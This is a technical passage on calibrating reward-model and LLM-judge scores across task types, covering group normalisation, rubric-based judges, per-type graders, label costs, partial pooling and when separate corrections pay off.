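advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy model writes four answers, A to D, to a request for a story. The last row shows a mathematics prompt for comparison.

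| Case | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 12, 14, 16, 10 | −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 |
| Every score 5 points too high | 17, 19, 21, 15 | −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 |
| Every score doubled | 24, 28, 32, 20 | −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 |
| An 8-point bonus for D's length | 12, 14, 16, 18 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Verifier on mathematics | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

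Normalisation removes the shift and the stretch and puts the story and the mathematics prompt on about the same scale. It can't remove the length bonus, which changes the order of the answers. D is the worst story but has the largest positive advantage, so training makes the policy model write more stories like it.

Some of the corrections in earlier sections have no effect in this kind of training. Dividing a reward model's scores by a temperature for each category only rescales them, so it has no effect. A score offset for one policy model has none either, because the same policy model wrote all four answers and the offset shifts all their scores equally. CHARM's offsets can matter here only through the fine-tuning that follows.

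Normalisation also removes information about how close the answers are. If the four stories score 15.00, 15.01, 15.02 and 14.99, their advantages are the same as in the first row of the table, even though gaps that small imply that people would split almost evenly on every pair. The policy model learns as much from a meaningless difference as from a large one. Creative writing may produce many such groups.

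When one answer receives two rewards, each reward needs its own normalisation. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics without reference answers. They gave each answer one reward for agreeing with the other answers in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another for the model's confidence in each word, on a scale that depends on vocabulary size. When they combined the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. Normalising each reward within the group and then averaging them avoided this. A developer who adds a style score to a test result for code would also have to choose whether to normalise before or after combining them.

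### Changing the criteria

New criteria can change which answer scores higher, so they can repair an ordering that rescaling leaves wrong. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a judge that compares two answers by following these steps:

1. Decide what kind of request the prompt is: a factual question, a professional question, creative writing, daily conversation, code generation, mathematical reasoning, language comprehension or something else.
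2. Write criteria for that kind of request and this particular question. They supplement four general criteria, which are following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness.
3. Compare the answers on every criterion.
4. Assign weights that add up to 100%, with more weight on harmlessness if either answer does badly on it.
5. Score each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion and compute the weighted average.

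The weights can decide which response scores higher. Suppose one poem scores 9 for following instructions and 5 for imagery, and another scores 7 and 8. The first poem wins by 7.8 to 7.3 if following instructions gets 70% of the weight and imagery gets 30%, but loses by 6.2 to 7.7 if those weights are swapped.

There is little evidence that the category step helps. The judge picked the preferred text in 57.5% of creative writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday copywriting pairs, while an ordinary reward model trained on far more data reached 64.7% and 62.8%. But the policy model trained with the judge scored higher on the team's own writing test, 3.84 to 2.83. The one trained with the reward model scored higher on a public writing benchmark, but Jia and colleagues discount that result because some of its answers had turned into gibberish. The judge's run also wrote about a seventh as much text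 explaining how well an answer met the request as the reward model's run did.

That comparison changed the training algorithm as well as the scorer. With the judge, each answer earned +1 if it beat a randomly chosen answer from the same group and −1 otherwise, which also removes the scale of the scores. No run left out the category step, which probably handled little variety because the judge had trained only on writing. In a human comparison that started from a stronger model, the judge's version won 28 times, tied 120 times and lost 18 times, a lead that chance could easily produce.

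*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) lets the judge choose a form of evaluation for each prompt. For a short story, the judge uses a holistic protocol, in which it lists four to seven aspects and then gives an overall score that need not be their average. For a travel plan with a budget and fixed dates, it uses a rubric of three to eight weighted, checkable criteria. In both cases, it writes the aspects or criteria from the prompt alone and applies them to every answer. In Writing-Zero, by contrast, the judge sees both answers before it writes its criteria, so an answer could influence the criteria used to judge it.

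The researchers tested the judge on 500-item samples from three benchmarks.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 64.7% | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| Always holistic | 69.8% | 62.7% | 69.5% |
| Always rubric | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.1% |
| Protocol chosen per prompt | 83.2% | 85.1% | 81.8% |

The accuracy in the last row is surprisingly high. A judge that only chose between the two fixed protocols could be right only on items where at least one of them was right. On JudgeBench, the holistic protocol failed on 37.3% of items and the rubric on 32.1%. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 12% of items, so even perfect choices would give 88% accuracy. The actual limit is probably lower, because a judge model tends to make similar mistakes under both protocols. Choosing the protocol therefore probably explains only part of the gain. The judge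 had also trained on 10,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, which could explain much of the rest if the fixed-protocol judges lacked that training.

The reinforcement learning ablation leaves the same doubt. Zhang, Wu and Lu trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. Replacing a direct judge with the new one raised the chat average from 42.1 to 45.0 and changed the other two averages by 0.3 points. The chat gain was 3.4 points when they added a method that protects earlier skills in later stages. Both chat gains are larger than the variation between repeated samples, which is about 1 point. But no run used the rubric for every chat prompt, so the gains can only be attributed to the judge as a whole.

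Better criteria can remove a bias towards length or lists, but they don't make the score a probability. A rubric score of 0.8 means an answer met about 80% of the criteria by weight, while a holistic score of 0.8 is an overall impression. People may accept answers scored 0.8 by the two methods at very different rates.

### A different grader for each type

Where a program can check the answer, developers can skip the judge. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-THINKER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four task types with these graders:

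- Symbolic matching checks the answer in mathematics.
- Unit tests check code.
- String matching checks general questions. The prompt lists the right answer among wrong ones, which lets the policy model copy its exact wording.
- An LLM judge compares pairs of texts in creative writing and calls each text preferred, tied or dispreferred.

A unit test isn't affected by headings or friendly phrasing, so this approach avoids the style bias that a judge might have when scoring code. But answers that differ only in ways the test can't detect get the same reward. In the earlier example of a slow function, both fixes would pass, so the better explanation would earn nothing extra. The approach also doesn't correct any errors in the judge for creative writing.

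A verifier may also add less than expected. When Yin and colleagues replaced the verifier with a reward model on the same mathematics prompts, MATH500 accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.8%. Accuracy on MBPP, a coding test, fell more, from 61.1% to 57.6%. They suggest that a strong reward model already captures some aspects of correctness.

Omni-Thinker normalised rewards within each prompt, yet the task types still interfered with each other. The table gives average accuracy for the first three task types and a win rate against GPT-4 for creative writing.

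| Training | Mathematics | General questions | Code | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| That type only | 56.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| All four mixed | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| One type after another | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Mixing all four types did worse than training on a single type in every column except creative writing. The best training order was code, mathematics, general questions and then writing. Its lead over mixing in mathematics is uncertain because more than half of that lead comes from one small set of competition problems. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that training on writing makes the model's word choices more random, and training on mathematics and code makes them less random. Calibrating the scores would not remove this conflict, because it doesn't come from the size of the rewards.

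Zhang, Wu and Lu also mixed task types after normalising the advantages within each one. Instruction following averaged 35.9, compared with 38.6 when they trained on that type alone. The drop is less certain in mathematics and chat, because the paper gives two different figures for training on each of those alone.

### One acceptance threshold for every type

Training compares answers to the same prompt, but many other uses of reward scores compare each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a team collects answers for a data set and keeps each one that a judge scores at 0.8 or higher. Each task type has 100 answers at each score, and the team later learns how many of those answers people find acceptable.

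| Judge's score | Acceptable, code | Acceptable, writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 80% |

The threshold keeps 200 answers of each type, of which 186 code answers and 140 writing answers are acceptable, or 326 out of 400. If the team instead fits a probability map for each type and keeps every answer with at least an 80% chance of being acceptable, it keeps all 300 code answers and the 100 writing answers that scored 0.9. Of these 400 answers, 346 are acceptable. A single map for both types would give 62.5%, 75% and 88% at the three scores, so the team would keep only the answers that scored 0.9 and discard 170 acceptable code answers.

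Rescaling doesn't help here, because normalising within a prompt only compares each answer with the others, so the best of four bad stories still gets a high score. Changing the criteria may improve the order of the answers, but a rubric score and a holistic score still need separate calibration maps before one threshold can work for both. Different graders produce outputs in different forms, such as "passed every test" and "preferred to another story". These become comparable only after the team has measured how often people accept the answers behind each result.

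Picking the best of several answers to one prompt requires neither a threshold nor a mapping from scores to probabilities. But if the answers come from different policy models, a reward model biased towards one of them can pick the wrong answer, and normalising the scores does not fix this. A score offset for each category or criteria that ignore the style behind the bias could correct it.

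## What category labels and human labels cost

Correcting for each task type requires sorting the prompts by type, which a language model can do cheaply but not perfectly. It may also require human labels to find out what people prefer within each type, and these usually cost far more.

### Sorting the prompts

For the category-wise version of CHARM, GPT-5 sorted 20,000 prompts into categories once, which took half as many model calls as generating the 40,000 answers the method already needs. The labels depend only on the prompts, so a team can reuse them for other reward models and pairs of policy models. Category-specific probability maps take more computation to run because the system has to classify every new prompt before choosing a map. If it misclassifies a prompt, it uses the wrong map.

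A team first has to choose the task types. Each type needs both human data and prompts that people judge in the same way, and these aims can conflict. For example, if the team splits coding prompts by whether a test can decide which response is better, Arena's coding rating won't match either half.

Prompts that fit more than one category need a rule for choosing a label. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gave each message one label, based on what the prompt was doing rather than what it mentioned. A prompt that supplies context and then asks for code counts as code writing. The rule makes labels consistent, but the researchers note that it undercounts emotional content, which often appears in task requests. It would also put the earlier request about a slow function under code, where the calibration correction fits it badly.

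The accuracy of automatic classifiers depends heavily on the category scheme. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a researcher labelled about 50 conversations from each of four countries without seeing the classifier's output. The classifier matched these labels in 88% of cases (kappa 0.82) when the choice was between work, coursework and personal use. A second scheme separated asking, doing and expressing, and the researcher agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels. The other conversations with that label were mostly requests that also contained some personal disclosure.

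LLMs also tend to make more labeling errors on items that people are unsure about. *Latent-IM* (2026) used an LLM to classify moves in a dialogue, such as explaining or asking. It matched the most common human label on 73.9% of all items, and on 90.5% of the items where all three annotators agreed. Neither study sorted prompts into code, mathematics, writing and factual questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well GPT-5 did this for CHARM.

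The "others" class is especially suspect because it collects whatever the remaining definitions miss, much as the expressing class collected mixed conversations. In CHARM it had the second-highest Mismatch Degree, and the same fitted offset applies to everything in it. Reading 50 of its prompts would show whether it contains a task type that needs its own correction.

The class is also the most likely to go out of date, since new kinds of request will usually land there first. Changing the classifier can also change the types assigned to the same prompts. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) used four LLMs to sort prompts from software developers, and they agreed only moderately on the type of prompt (kappa about 0.55). Agreement was lowest, at about 0.43, on the stage of development a prompt belonged to. One model put more than half of the prompts under planning and design, while two others put more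 than half under a general label. A team that switches classifiers therefore has to refit its corrections, or at least check them.

### When a fifth of the factual questions are mathematics

Suppose 20% of the prompts filed as factual questions are really mathematics. In the earlier constant-lead example, the overrated Gemma model leads GPT-4o-mini by 2.77 points on factual questions and by 0.51 in mathematics, and the target win rate is 0.446. The offset Δ for the contaminated file has to satisfy

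0.8 × σ(2.77 + Δ) + 0.2 × σ(0.51 + Δ) = 0.446

The solution is about −2.65 instead of −2.99. The table shows the Gemma model's win rate after the correction.

| Offset fitted on | Offset | Win rate, real factual questions | Win rate, misfiled mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions only | −2.99 | 0.45 | – |
| File with 10% mathematics | −2.83 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| File with 20% mathematics | −2.65 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
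| Both types in equal numbers (one shared offset) | −1.93 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

Misfiled prompts move a category's separate offset towards the shared one. If 20% of the prompts filed as factual questions are actually mathematics prompts, the real factual questions end up 8 points from the target, compared with 25 points under a shared offset. The misfiled mathematics prompts do worse than they would with a shared offset, because they receive a correction meant for a type with a much larger error.

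A small manual check can fix most of this. The contaminated file has an implied win rate of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.876. If the team knows that a fifth of the file is mathematics, and takes 0.62 from the correctly filed mathematics prompts, it can calculate the factual win rate as (0.876 − 0.2 × 0.62) / 0.8 = 0.94. Reading 100 prompts from the file would estimate the contaminated share to within about 8 points, and deciding whether a prompt is mathematics takes much less time than comparing two long answers.

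### From 384 labels to 9,200

Sorted prompts show how the reward model scores each type, but not what people prefer. If people compare n pairs of answers, the 95% margin of error on a win rate w is about 1.96 × √(w(1 − w) / n). The margin is widest when w is 0.5, so a margin of 0.05 needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384 comparisons

Six task types need about 2,300 comparisons. A probability map has to be right at each level of the judge's confidence, not just on average, so checking four confidence bands in each type to the same precision takes about 9,200.

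Rare types raise the cost further if people label prompts before sorting them by type. If a type makes up 5% of traffic, it takes about 7,700 random prompts to get 384 of that type. A classifier can sort those prompts first and pass on only the ones that fit. Even if a fifth of the prompts it passes on are misclassified, people have to look at 480 prompts instead of 7,700.

Ties can raise or lower the number of votes needed, depending on how they are counted. In one set of 7,738 Chatbot Arena votes, 70% had a winner. The margin is estimated from only those decided votes, so estimating it to within 0.05 would take about 550 votes in total. But if a tie counts as half a win, the results of an even match vary less with 30% ties than with none, and about 270 votes are enough to estimate the win rate to the same precision.

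The easiest way to use fewer labels is to accept a wider margin of error. Near the target of 0.446, an error of 0.05 in the win rate moves a constant-lead offset by about 0.2. CHARM's offsets for the six types range from −0.73 to −2.99, so doubling that error would still leave most of them far apart. A margin of 0.10 needs only 96 comparisons per type, or 576 for all six. Simple maps also need fewer labels than the band-by-band count suggests, because one temperature uses the labels from every band. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new task usually improved on the raw scores.

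### Borrowing labels from the other types

Partial pooling uses the other types to steady an estimate based on few labels. The estimate for a type is a weighted average:

pooled estimate = ω × (the type's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the overall estimate)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the sampling variance of the type's own estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true values across types. If the types differ a lot, or if a type has many labels, ω is close to 1 and the type's estimate barely changes.

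For example, people may agree with a judge on 75% of all comparisons but on only 60% of creative writing comparisons. Suppose true agreement rates vary between task types with a standard deviation of 8 points, so τ² is 0.0064. The table uses V = 0.25 / n.

| Creative writing labels | Standard error of its own estimate | ω | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.72 | 0.64 |
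| 384 | 2.6 points | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The other types contribute as much information as 0.25 / τ² extra labels, which here is 39. That would reduce the number of labels needed for a margin of 0.10 from 96 to 57, but for a margin of 0.05 only from 384 to 345. Partial pooling therefore helps most when a type has a few dozen labels.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested the idea on raters instead of task types. Some people use the whole of a 100-point scale while others give nearly everything between 60 and 80, so one map from reward to rating fits few of them well. Raj fitted a line for each rater, rating = α × reward + β, and used the weights above to pull each rater's α and β towards the average. The data came from PRISM, where people from 75 countries rated answers. The table shows the root mean square error when predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 raters.

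| Map from reward to rating | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone, and separate lines reduced it by 7.0%. The difference matters more when labels are scarce. In tests with fewer ratings per person, separate lines needed about 20 ratings each to match the single line, while partial pooling beat it with five or more. With about three, partial pooling was worse than the single line, so Raj recommends waiting until each rater has five.

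These thresholds may not apply to task types. Raj could estimate τ² from more than a thousand raters, but a team with six task types has only six values. Even in the ideal case of normally distributed true values, the standard error of a variance estimated from six values is about 63% of the variance, compared with 4% for 1,394 values. With 25 labels per type, the team in the example could easily estimate τ² as zero and conclude that the types don't differ.

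Most of the gain also came from β, the rater's general generosity. Pooling β alone cut the error by 7.5%, and pooling α alone by 0.7%. A constant like β cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, so the gain may be smaller on preference data. The result on MultiPref's preference data fits this, with a gain of 0.5%. Raj's formula for forecasting the gain from a short pilot had predicted 18.0% there, although it was accurate to within 0.2 points on four sets of ratings. Raj attributes the failure to the formula's assumption that differences are normally distributed, which ordered preferences violate.

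One of those four data sets groups ratings by Reddit forum, which is closer to grouping by task type. Treating the forums separately reduced the error by 8.0%, but they had so many ratings that ω was almost 1. Partial pooling was therefore nearly the same as fitting each forum separately.

Partial pooling can make estimates worse for unusual groups. It made predictions worse for 28% of the raters, and if a task type differs from the rest, as creative writing may, pulling its estimate toward the average moves it furthest from its true value.

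*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) proposes partial pooling across rubrics, which are sets of scoring criteria, so that a new rubric with only five human labels can also use labels from the others. This is much closer to what a team with several task types needs, but Morandi's experiments use a single rubric and so don't test the pooling. They do show when extra labels stop helping a simple map. The experiments use GPT-4's scores in place of human ratings and create an artificial judge by distorting those scores in a known way.

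With 100 labels, a straight-line map and a flexible neural network had about the same average error, though the line reproduced the spread of the scores better. With 1,500 labels, the network's average error was 0.320 on a five-point scale and the line's was 0.359. Morandi estimates that the line improves little after 30 to 50 labels. Collecting hundreds of labels for one task type therefore makes sense only with a map flexible enough to use them.

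If the line's slope is probably below about 0.3, it also gives an early warning that the judge's scores hardly follow human ratings on that rubric. In that case, Morandi recommends investigating the judge's prompt instead of collecting more labels for the correction.

### Deciding where the next label goes

A pilot can show where additional labels would reduce the error most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, developed such a scheme for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let p be the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ the share of correct answers it accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers it rejects. The true share of correct answers is then

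θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Human labels are needed only to estimate q₀ and q₁. If p = 0.4, q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, then θ is 0.17, so most of the accepted answers are wrong. With a very large number of judged answers, the variance of the estimate is

[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that people call incorrect and correct. The team labels a pilot of, say, ten answers of each kind, makes rough estimates of q₀ and q₁, and divides the remaining budget to make this variance as small as possible. Adding one success and one failure to each count keeps a perfect pilot from suggesting that a group needs no more labels.

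In the example, 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers give a 95% margin of about 12.6 points. Labelling 177 incorrect answers and 23 correct ones narrows it to 10.0. But a random sample of 200 would contain about 167 incorrect answers and have a margin of 10.1, so choosing the split has little advantage over random sampling unless the judge makes one kind of mistake much more often than the other. Lee and colleagues also point out that a team can only sometimes influence the mix, since nobody knows whether an answer is correct until it is labelled.

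Task types are easier to target, because a classifier can sort the prompts before anyone labels them. Suppose six types make up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of traffic, and the team wants the smallest average squared error across all traffic. Sampling at random gives the largest type the most labels, and giving every type the same number favours the small types, but both plans produce the same average squared error. The best plan makes the number of labels proportional to the square root of each type's share. With 1,200 labels, the largest type gets 332 and each of the smallest gets 118, and the average squared error is 13% lower than under either other plan. After a pilot, the team can also move labels away from types where the shared correction already works.

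### Many judges and a few human votes

LLM judgements are cheap, so a team might use many of them to reduce the number of human votes it needs. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, did this with 21 LLM judges and more than 410,000 judgements on three sets of human preferences. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. The method then works in three steps:

1. It fits a Bradley-Terry model for each judge, with an extra term for the judge's preference for the answer shown first, and so gets a score for every policy model.
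2. It extracts the pattern of scores that the judges share.
3. It uses the human votes to decide how far to stretch that shared pattern. In an adaptive version, the human votes can also change the pattern itself.

With 20 policy models, estimating scores from human votes alone requires fitting 19 score differences, while stretching the judges' shared pattern requires fitting only one number. Cai and colleagues prove that, with n human votes, the expected excess log loss is about 19 / (2n) for human votes alone and 1 / (2n) + Δ for the stretched pattern, where Δ is the loss that remains because the judges' pattern differs from human preferences. The stretched pattern therefore has lower expected loss when n × Δ is below 9, or fewer than 900 votes if Δ is 0.01.

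On the Chatbot Arena data, fits to human votes alone needed at least 800 votes to produce usable scores in every random split. With all 21 judges, Cai and colleagues got a ranking close to the held-out human ranking from far fewer human votes. When they kept only 2,000 LLM judgements, adding human votes improved the adaptive version but barely improved the version with a fixed pattern.

DIAL could supply the human win rates that the category-wise version of CHARM lacks. For factual questions, a few hundred votes might be enough to stretch a shared pattern fitted to that type. But if most of the 21 judges overrate the Gemma model, as some LLM judges do, the shared pattern will contain the same error, and stretching it can't change the order of the models. The adaptive version could correct this, but only with enough human votes on the Gemma model. Cai and colleagues also report that the shared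 pattern fails for some subgroups of the Arena data, which is a reason to test it within each task type.

### Where more labels stop helping

Subasic and colleagues measured how the error of corrected judge scores falls as the number of human labels grows. Their preferred method, streaming quantile matching, keeps a running count of how often the judge and the human raters give each score from 1 to 5, and updates the map from judge scores to human scores after every new label. They held back 30% of each data set for testing and fitted the maps on the rest.

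Methods that fit all their labels at once improved by only 4.3% when given the whole pool instead of a tenth of it. Methods that learn label by label, or in small batches, typically came within 5% of the full-pool error after training on 23–34% of the pool. Dividing the judgements in each data set by the number of judges and rated qualities suggests that a tenth of a pool is about 60 to 170 labels, and 23–34% is about 140 to 590. The small gain from the remaining 90% of the labels fits Morandi's estimate that simple maps learn most of what they can from the first few dozen labels.

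The results also suggest that a team would lose little by collecting 100 to 200 labels for each type and then stopping, at least for ratings on a five-point scale. Stopping after 200 labels left the error 5–6% above the lowest reached at any point in the same run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Five rules for detecting when the error had levelled off all did worse on average, sometimes because they stopped far too early.

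The exception was BiGGen Bench, which covers nine different abilities and has a separate rubric for every prompt. No method came close to the threshold on it, regardless of the number of labels. The researchers conclude that it is worth fitting a separate map for each quality or rubric. They consider how to fit several different tasks jointly an open problem.

The recommendation is reasonable, but BiGGen Bench doesn't test it, because the researchers fitted one map to all nine abilities and didn't try a separate map for each. FLASK is a partial counterexample to the idea that mixing tasks always ruins a shared map, since the researchers also combined its different skills into a single quality score and the maps worked well. Partial pooling is an obvious way to fit the maps jointly, and Morandi's version for rubrics could be tested on the same data.

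### When a separate correction pays

A shared correction misses each type by some amount, and a separate correction adds sampling error because it uses fewer labels. Let B be the shared correction's miss on a type, R the miss that would remain after a separate fit (for instance because of misfiled prompts), and V the sampling variance of the type's own estimate. If the shared correction rests on so many labels that its own sampling error is negligible, the separate one has the smaller expected squared error when

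B² − R² > V

Separate calibration helps only if the bias it removes exceeds the sampling error it adds. If nothing is misfiled and the win rate is near 0.5, V is 0.25 / n for n human votes, so the break-even number of votes is 0.25 / B².

| Miss of the shared correction | Votes at which a separate one breaks even | Votes at which its typical error is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | 2,500 |
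| 5 points | 100 | 400 |
| 10 points | 25 | 100 |
| 20 points | 6 | 25 |

The theorem in DIAL leads to the same rule. Adding one parameter helps when n × Δ exceeds ½, and for a small miss, Δ is about B² / (2w(1 − w)). Substituting this gives B² > V, where V = w(1 − w) / n.

A team can't observe B, the true gap between a task type and the shared map. It can only measure the gap between the type's own estimate and the shared one. Chance enlarges the measured gap, so its square is on average B² + V, where V is the variance of the type's own estimate. Splitting the type improves accuracy when B² is greater than V, so the measured gap should exceed about 1.4 standard errors before a team splits it. Suppose a shared map predicts that people agree with the judge on 75% of writing comparisons, but 100 labels show 68% agreement. The standard error is 4.7 points and the threshold is 6.6, so the 7-point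 gap barely justifies a separate map.

For CHARM with a single target win rate, the sampling error comes from the scored prompts rather than from human votes, and is at most 1.6 points for a type with 1,000 prompts. In the earlier constant-lead calculation, the shared offset missed the target by 4 points in code and by much more in the other five types. The rule therefore favours splitting all six, though code benefits least.

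Zhu and colleagues kept one global offset to avoid the "complexity in labeling and processing" categories. But sorting takes a single pass and no human labels, which is little work next to the rest of their method. The small measured gain, 0.9 points on RM-Bench from a single run, is a better reason for caution. Even that uncertain gain probably justifies the extra pass for a team that has already built the pipeline. The complexity argument would be much stronger against separate probability maps, which need human labels for every type and a classifier that runs on every prompt.

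Setting a separate target for each task type requires human votes. In coding, the human win rate for the Gemma model is 5 to 6 points below the shared target, so a separate target based on about 80 votes would be as accurate as the shared one, and Arena already had more than a thousand. For factual questions, a team would have to collect the votes itself. If human preferences there also differ from the overall rate by about 5 points, a target based on 100 votes would be about as accurate as the shared one, and halving the error would take about 400.

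The rule can also help decide which types to merge. The fitted offsets for mathematics (−0.73) and instruction following (−0.94) are so close that one offset for the pair would miss each type by under 3 points. Separate offsets fitted from human votes would need about 370 votes per type just to break even with the shared one. Factual questions (−2.99) and "others" (−2.82) are even closer. Merging both pairs would leave four types, and it would no longer matter if GPT-5 confused the two types within a pair. But the offsets are known to be this close for only one reward model and one pair of policy models, and only if people prefer the Gemma model equally often on both types in each pair.
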